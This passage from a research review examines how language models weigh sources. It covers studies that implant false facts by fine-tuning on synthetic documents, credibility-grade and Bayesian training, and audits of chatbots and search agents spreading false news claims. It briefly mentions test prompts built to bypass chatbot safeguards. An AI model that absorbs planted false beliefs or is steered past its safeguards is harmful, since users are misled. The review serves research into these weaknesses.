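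In Churina and colleagues' study, models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false. This rose to 27–33% when half were false and to more than 55% when at least 90% were, with the largest model reaching about 64%. Individual answers tended to stay stable for long periods and then switch rapidly. As in Metales and colleagues' simulated news learner, repetition changed what the models stored. The study didn't vary source reliability, so it shows the effect of frequency but not whether a reliable source could have counteracted it.

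A model that repeats a false claim when asked about it may not rely on that claim in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents, and the models then gave the false answer to between 95.8% and 100% of direct questions. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on truthful documents. Tests that use only direct questions can therefore overstate how much training has changed a model's decisions.

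### Web addresses and warnings in the training text

If models can learn which sources are useful, naming the source in each training document might help them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested this by putting the web address before each document. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way needed 33% less data to match the average test performance of an ordinary model. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion.

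These gains don't show that the models gave more weight to reliable sites, since a model can use an address to predict a site's style and subjects without judging whether its claims are true. The first study also tested hashed addresses, codes that no longer name the site, and concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* tested labelling each document with a score for its educational quality, which is closer to a reliability grade, and found no noticeable benefit.

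A more direct test is to train a model on text that it has reason to doubt. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written documents that presented false facts as true. Before this training, the model rated the documents on many of the subjects as clearly machine-written, often nearly as strongly as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. It still adopted the false facts after training. Studies of prompts found a similar gap between what models recognise about a source and how much it influences them. However, machine-written documents can be accurate, so the model may not have recognised that the claims were false.

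The wording of a warning may affect whether models learn from it. gabeorosan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes informal experiments in which models mostly ignored the statement "The document below is false" during training. The models believed the false facts significantly less when the text was attributed to a known fiction writer, or when a credible expert denied the claim. gabeorosan suggests that these framings work better because they resemble text the model has seen before. One person's unfinished experiments can't establish this, but they are a reason to test several kinds of warning before concluding that none work.

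### Teaching a model to use credibility grades

The models in the 2023 experiments learned how far to trust two particular labels. A model can learn to rank outlets in the same way if they appear often in its training text. For a new source, the model has to use a grade that someone else supplies or infer reliability from evidence in the prompt.

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) taught models to use credibility grades supplied with each passage. They graded the passages in existing sets of questions and documents as high, medium or low. GPT-3.5 then wrote an explanation of each correct answer that referred to these grades, and the researchers trained Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to produce the explanations. The training grades reflected only how well a passage matched the question, but the test grades also reflected its date or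 source.

One test contained multiple-choice questions about the news, with three invented articles for every real one. Another mixed current articles with outdated or irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when every model's prompt included the grades.

| Model | Invented news | Outdated news |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained without grades | 38% | 59% |
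| Llama 2 7B, trained with grades | 44% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B, trained with grades | 61% | 84% |

The skill carried over from grades for relevance to grades for age and source. On invented news, however, most of Llama 2's improvement came from practice at answering questions. Training without grades raised its score by 17 points, and training with them added 6 more. The grades may not account for all of those 6 points, because the model trained without them also learned from plain answers instead of explanations.

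These models never had to judge credibility themselves, and their results depended on the quality of the grades. When Pan and colleagues replaced the automatic grades with correct ones, the smaller Llama model's average score on three sets of general questions rose by 14 points. *CrEst* (2025) proposes estimating the grades from how similar the retrieved documents are to one another, which avoids grading by hand. If such a method treats similarity as a sign of credibility, copies of one article could raise each other's grades.

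### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

A model could instead learn to draw conclusions from a record. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this with records of people's choices. In their main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know. The user then reveals the right choice, and the assistant tries again with new flights. After five rounds, a program that applied Bayes' rule to the choices was right 81% of the time. Without training on the task, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were right 37% or 38% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and barely improved after the first round.

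The researchers trained one copy of each model to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. They trained another copy on the flights the users chose. The table gives the range across the three models in the final round.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38% | 53–62% | 68–76% |
| Hotels | 36–41% | 48–56% | 59–66% |
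| Web shopping | 43–59% | 61–66% | 69–73% |

Imitating the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than learning the correct answers, even for hotels and shopping, which the models hadn't trained on. A likely reason is that nothing in the first round's prompt shows whether the user cares about price. Training on the correct answer then pushes the model towards a choice it had no evidence for, while the Bayesian program makes the best guess the evidence allows.

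The same problem arises with sources. If a witness is right four times out of five, training on the truth penalises a model in the fifth case for believing the witness, even though that was the right judgement given the witness's record. These penalties average out over many cases, but a Bayesian teacher would reward the right judgement in every case. Qiu and colleagues tested only whether models could infer what users wanted, so their results make it plausible, but don't show, that models could learn to infer reliability this way.

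### Teaching a model to count observations once

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models on source records and the provenance of each report. Each prompt asks a yes-or-no question about an invented situation, such as whether a valve is open. It states the prior probability, how many of each source's past measurements were right and wrong, and whether each report is a new observation or a relay of an earlier one. The correct probability is calculated with the same correction for short records as in the binder example.

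The training compares versions of the same case. For some versions, the model learns the exact probability. For others, it learns only how its answers should relate to each other:

total loss = *L*(probability) + 4 × *L*(relay) + 2 × *L*(new evidence) + *L*(order)

*L*(relay) penalises any change in the model's answer when a relay or an irrelevant observation arrives. *L*(new evidence) penalises a change of the wrong size when a new observation arrives, including after a series of relays. A new observation should change the log-odds by the same amount whether it follows no relays or eight. *L*(order) penalises a change in the answer when the same reports appear in a different order.

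Huang and colleagues compared this method with training on exact probabilities alone, using Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which both have about 4 billion parameters. They measured each model's answer by the relative probability it gave to "YES" and "NO" as the next word. The first two rows of the table are in log-odds, and lower is better. The last row compares a relay with a new observation that has the same author and the same result. A score of 1 would mean the model distinguished them by the right amount.

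| Measure | Qwen, probabilities only | Qwen, full method | Phi, probabilities only | Phi, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error after new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Distinction between relay and new observation | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

An upward change of 1.01 would take a model from 80% confidence to about 92% without any new evidence, while a change of 0.09 would take it only to about 81%. The last two rows show that the models hadn't simply learned to ignore later reports, which was also a risk in Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning against repetition. However, the comparison gives the full method an advantage, because training on probabilities alone used no examples containing a pure relay. Some of the gain may come merely from seeing relays in training rather than from how the method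 compares versions.

The skill carried over to new source names, new subjects such as soil contamination, longer chains of relays and differently worded prompts. Since the new sources had no reputation from training, the models had to use the records in the prompt. When the prompts contained unfamiliar prior probabilities and track records, the models' responses to new evidence also improved, but by less, and the probabilities they gave became less accurate. In a simulation where people repeated the model's claims back to it more often when it was confident, the method reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure.

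All these tests used the same kind of invented prompt, which correctly stated where every report came from. Huang and colleagues leave detecting hidden copying to other methods, and they haven't tested their own method on larger models or real documents. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol handled stated copying almost perfectly without special training, so the method may be most useful for small models.

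## Observations of search assistants and research agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents that the model read, but a deployed search assistant has to find its own. It writes a query, a search system picks and ranks pages from its index, software extracts their text, and the model writes an answer with links. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong answer, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model weighed its sources badly.

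### Tests with false news claims

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three kinds of prompt NewsGuard uses: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request meant to bypass the model's safeguards. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated 10 false claims more than 28% of the time.

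The best-known result is in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Ten chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of prompts in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all their other answers corrected the false claim, corrections rose from 51% to 65% of prompts, but the share of false answers among the prompts they answered also rose, from 26% to 35%.

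These figures also depend on which claims NewsGuard picks. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives failure rates, including refusals, of 40% for June 2025 and 25% for July. Comparisons between chatbots are even less precise. Euronews (2025) lists August 2025 rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's Pi. With 10 claims and three prompts for each, the gap between Claude and Gemini would be two answers out of 30.

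NewsGuard blames web search for the rise, because it exposes chatbots to unreliable sites, including some that influence operations set up to spread falsehoods. But chatbots can also find false claims on sites that NewsGuard rates as trustworthy. In June 2025 NewsGuard tested chatbots on the false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. It found the claim in The Telegraph, which it scores 75 out of 100 for trustworthiness, and on News.com.au, which it scores 100. A model that weighed sources exactly as NewsGuard does could still have repeated the claim.

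*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared six chatbots with four search engines. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. They put these questions to the chatbots and search engines in July 2026.

NPR checked whether each chatbot's reply opened with a correct answer or challenge, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It counted replies that did all three as debunks and replies that did none as complete failures. About three-quarters of replies were debunks. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 replies (7%), compared with 18 of 120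 cases (15%) for the search engines.

The two rates measure different things. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one link that didn't repeat it was enough to pass, even if few users would open that link. The AI summaries above the results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries did well, but Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared.

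When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, when it came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Historians would call this a failure of external criticism. Meta AI did warn that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its reply.

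NPR also found that Claude's failed replies cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. Those sources may have misled it, or there may have been little else to find about those narratives. Abu-Fadel reports research by Morgan Wack and others that makes the second explanation plausible. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had covered, and 76% of the rest. Full Fact (2026), however, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had published fact checks of the same claims.

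### Where errors about the day's news begin

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to find where chatbots make errors. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories in six languages. The 2,100 questions produced 12,600 answers, and 88% were correct. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, and GPT-4o mini lowest at 69%. When the chatbots answered one day's questions without options, their accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

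Three language models then classified the 1,497 wrong answers. The last column of the table shows whether weighing evidence badly could explain each kind of error.

| Error | Share | Could bad weighing explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search found too little relevant material | 39% | No |
| The chatbot answered from a related page with different details | 33% | Only if a better page was also available to it |
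| The model put its own reasoning or beliefs above the evidence | 8% | Yes |
| The model misread the evidence, for example by confusing people or dates | 11% | Mostly not |
| The answer was in the wrong format | 9% | No |

Bad weighing of evidence could therefore explain at most about two-fifths of the errors, and perhaps far fewer. The classification is approximate, since all three models agreed on only 55% of the cases. Suzgun and colleagues also note that the model writes the search query and helps select the sources, so it can still contribute to a failed search.

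In one error from the second row, a chatbot said that 10% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while an English-language industry site gave 10–12%. The test marked the answer wrong because its questions came from the BBC articles. A reader who had found only the industry site would have had no reason to say 7%, and the two figures may describe different groups or years.

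Such substitutions were most common in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The problem therefore seems to come mainly from what the search systems find.

Another test used questions with a subtle false premise, which came closer to the laboratory distinction between whether a model recognizes a problem and whether that recognition influences its answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time, so in at least 25% of cases it flagged the premise and still answered wrongly. The same was true of Claude 4.5 Sonnet in at least 32% of cases, since it flagged 78% and answered 46% correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered 70%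 correctly, often because its search had found the right facts. As in Zhang and colleagues' binder scenarios, whether a model flags a problem is a poor guide to what it will answer.

### What citations reveal

A model's citations are an imperfect record of which sources it trusts, because other factors affect them too. In Suzgun's study, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles, so a model whose developer complies will rarely cite the BBC, however much the model trusts it.

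The largest recent audit covers the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. The sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the sites on the first page of results. About 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on that first page.

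This suggests that something in Google's system favours credible sites, but the audit can't show whether it is the model or the search software. The scores also covered only 60% of the cited links and 49% of the first-page links. An earlier study, which Xu and colleagues discuss, sorted sites into broad classes and found that the overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search did.

Xu and colleagues then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check each one against the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed. The researchers left out social media pages and videos, which may have supported some of the claims in the 7%.

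Overviews that cited better sources weren't noticeably more faithful to them, so choosing good sources and reporting them accurately are separate problems. Only the 1.4% of claims with conflicting sources directly required the model to weigh one cited page against another, and the audit didn't establish which page was right.

An audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, published in October 2025, also counted sourcing problems. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 45% of the AI assistants' responses had a significant problem, and 31% had problems with sourcing. A correct statement with a link to the wrong page is a sourcing problem, but it doesn't mean that the model trusted that page.

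Political bias in citations is similarly hard to trace. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner. The bias was less obvious in Gemini, but 99.4% of its citations were to sources outside the ten outlets studied, which left little to measure. The models Yang and Menczer tested also favoured left-leaning outlets when given only web addresses, which suggests that part of the bias is in the models. But *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites earlier research in which Google's ordinary results also leaned left, and an assistant that picked pages at random from such results would show the same bias.

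### Agents that choose for a user

Agents increasingly use search results to make choices, such as which hotel to book. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested whether models have hidden preferences among news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and shopping platforms. It found strong preferences, especially in large models, and the models largely shared them. In two case studies with real data, models' selection of news stories depended more on the source than on the content.

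*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) followed 12 agent models through complete searches for products, hotels and papers. It compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results, so neither quality nor ranking could explain differences in how often the models picked them. Every model favoured some sources and avoided others. When the better item came from an avoided source and an item that met one requirement fewer came from a favoured one, the models picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never did so when the sources were swapped.

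The researchers also found that hiding an item's source weakened the preference, and that labelling the item with a favoured source's name made agents select it more often. The name itself therefore affects choices, as Schuster and colleagues found with invented sources, and here the effect appeared in complete searches.

Some of this preference may be good judgement. If a listing doesn't mention a refund policy, the booking site's reputation is evidence about it. Consistent with this, the agents' preferences weakened when the researchers supplied the missing information. A prompt that countered the models' preconceptions also weakened them. The researchers identified training as a second cause. If the better items in training often come from one site, a model can learn to look for the site's name instead of checking the requirements.

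### Counting pages and counting origins

None of these audits checked whether several cited pages shared an origin. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, score this separately from the number of pages. Their method takes a question, the documents the agent retrieved, and its answer with citations, then runs a series of checks, stopping at the first failure. They applied it to 256 answers that had already passed an automatic correctness test, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent.

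| Check | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|
| The main claim cites a relevant document | 23 |
| At least two cited documents support it | 4 |
| Those documents have at least two independent origins | 85 |
| The answer acknowledges any conflict among the sources | 32 |
| The answer summarises agreement accurately, or attributes and settles the conflict | 27 |
| Passed every check | 85 |

A test that only counted supporting pages would have passed 229 of these answers. In 85 of them, or 37%, the pages didn't have two independent origins. This fits the laboratory finding that many models treat copies as corroboration, but it is weaker evidence of double counting, because an assistant that links to three copies of a report may be no more confident than if it had linked to one. Some claims also don't need a second origin, such as an official election result from the body that counted the votes.

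The documents that the search finds also limit how well an answer can score. If every supporting page comes from one press release, no honest answer can pass the third check. The low score is then due to the search or the available evidence, and the best the model can do is say that it has only one source.

To examine the models alone, Zhao and colleagues gave three open-weight models the same documents from the 256 searches and had them write new answers from those documents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed one of the first three checks in 52% of cases, Qwen3-8B in 70% and GPT-OSS-120B in 84%. Since all three had the same documents, these differences must come from how the models used and cited them. The rates aren't comparable with Yuanbao's, because the researchers hadn't removed these models' wrong answers.

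They also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for passing more checks. On 512 questions with frozen documents, its average score rose from 2.8 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Much of this gain came from learning to cite anything relevant, since failures at the first check fell from 186 to 20. Failures at the independence check rose from 123 to 172, but only because more answers reached it, and the share of those answers that failed fell from 43% to 35%. The training therefore improved the use of independent sources much less than the average score suggests.

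### Separating search faults from weighing faults

Freezing the documents can be part of a wider test that shows where each fault occurs. The tester first saves everything from a live search: the query, the list of results, the text the model received, and the answer with its links.

| Where the fault lies | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Index | The search system has no copy of the best page because its publisher blocks AI companies | Search for the page by its exact title |
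| Ranking | The best page is in the results, but too low for the model to receive it | Look further down the list |
| Fetched text | A paywall cuts off the relevant paragraph | Compare the saved text with the full page |
| Model | The model receives both a good and a bad page and follows the bad one | Rerun the model on the same documents and change one feature of a source |
| Citation | The answer is right, but its link leads to the wrong page | Check each claim against the linked page |

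Suppose an assistant gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. In 20 of those cases, none of the saved documents contains the right answer. When the tester adds one reliable page that does and changes nothing else, the model answers 16 of the 20 correctly, so those 16 errors came from the search. In the other 14 cases, the model already had a good page and still failed. When the tester gives it only that page, it answers 9 correctly. It could evidently read the page in those cases, but the other documents misled it. The remaining 5 are reading errors, since the model fails even with the good page alone.

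Even the 9 errors don't prove bad weighing, because the evidence may have favoured the wrong answer, as with the cargo plane. To find out, the tester uses matched pairs on the same documents. One version might state that a source has a poor record, or that two of the pages reprint a third, and the tester checks whether the answer changes as it should. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) supports including a condition with carefully chosen documents, because models in that study needed them to check political claims reliably, even when they could reason and search the web.

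Outside auditors can't always run such tests, because companies may not reveal what the model read. In Suzgun's study, the Gemini models' citations included coded links that the researchers' software couldn't trace to the original pages.

A careful person who notices that three articles quote one press release will look for another source, but a model tested on frozen documents can't. The tester therefore needs live runs too, which record whether the agent searches again after finding only copies of one source. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources a second time. Repeating that request with the original documents frozen would show whether the improvement comes from new pages or from a better reading of the old ones.
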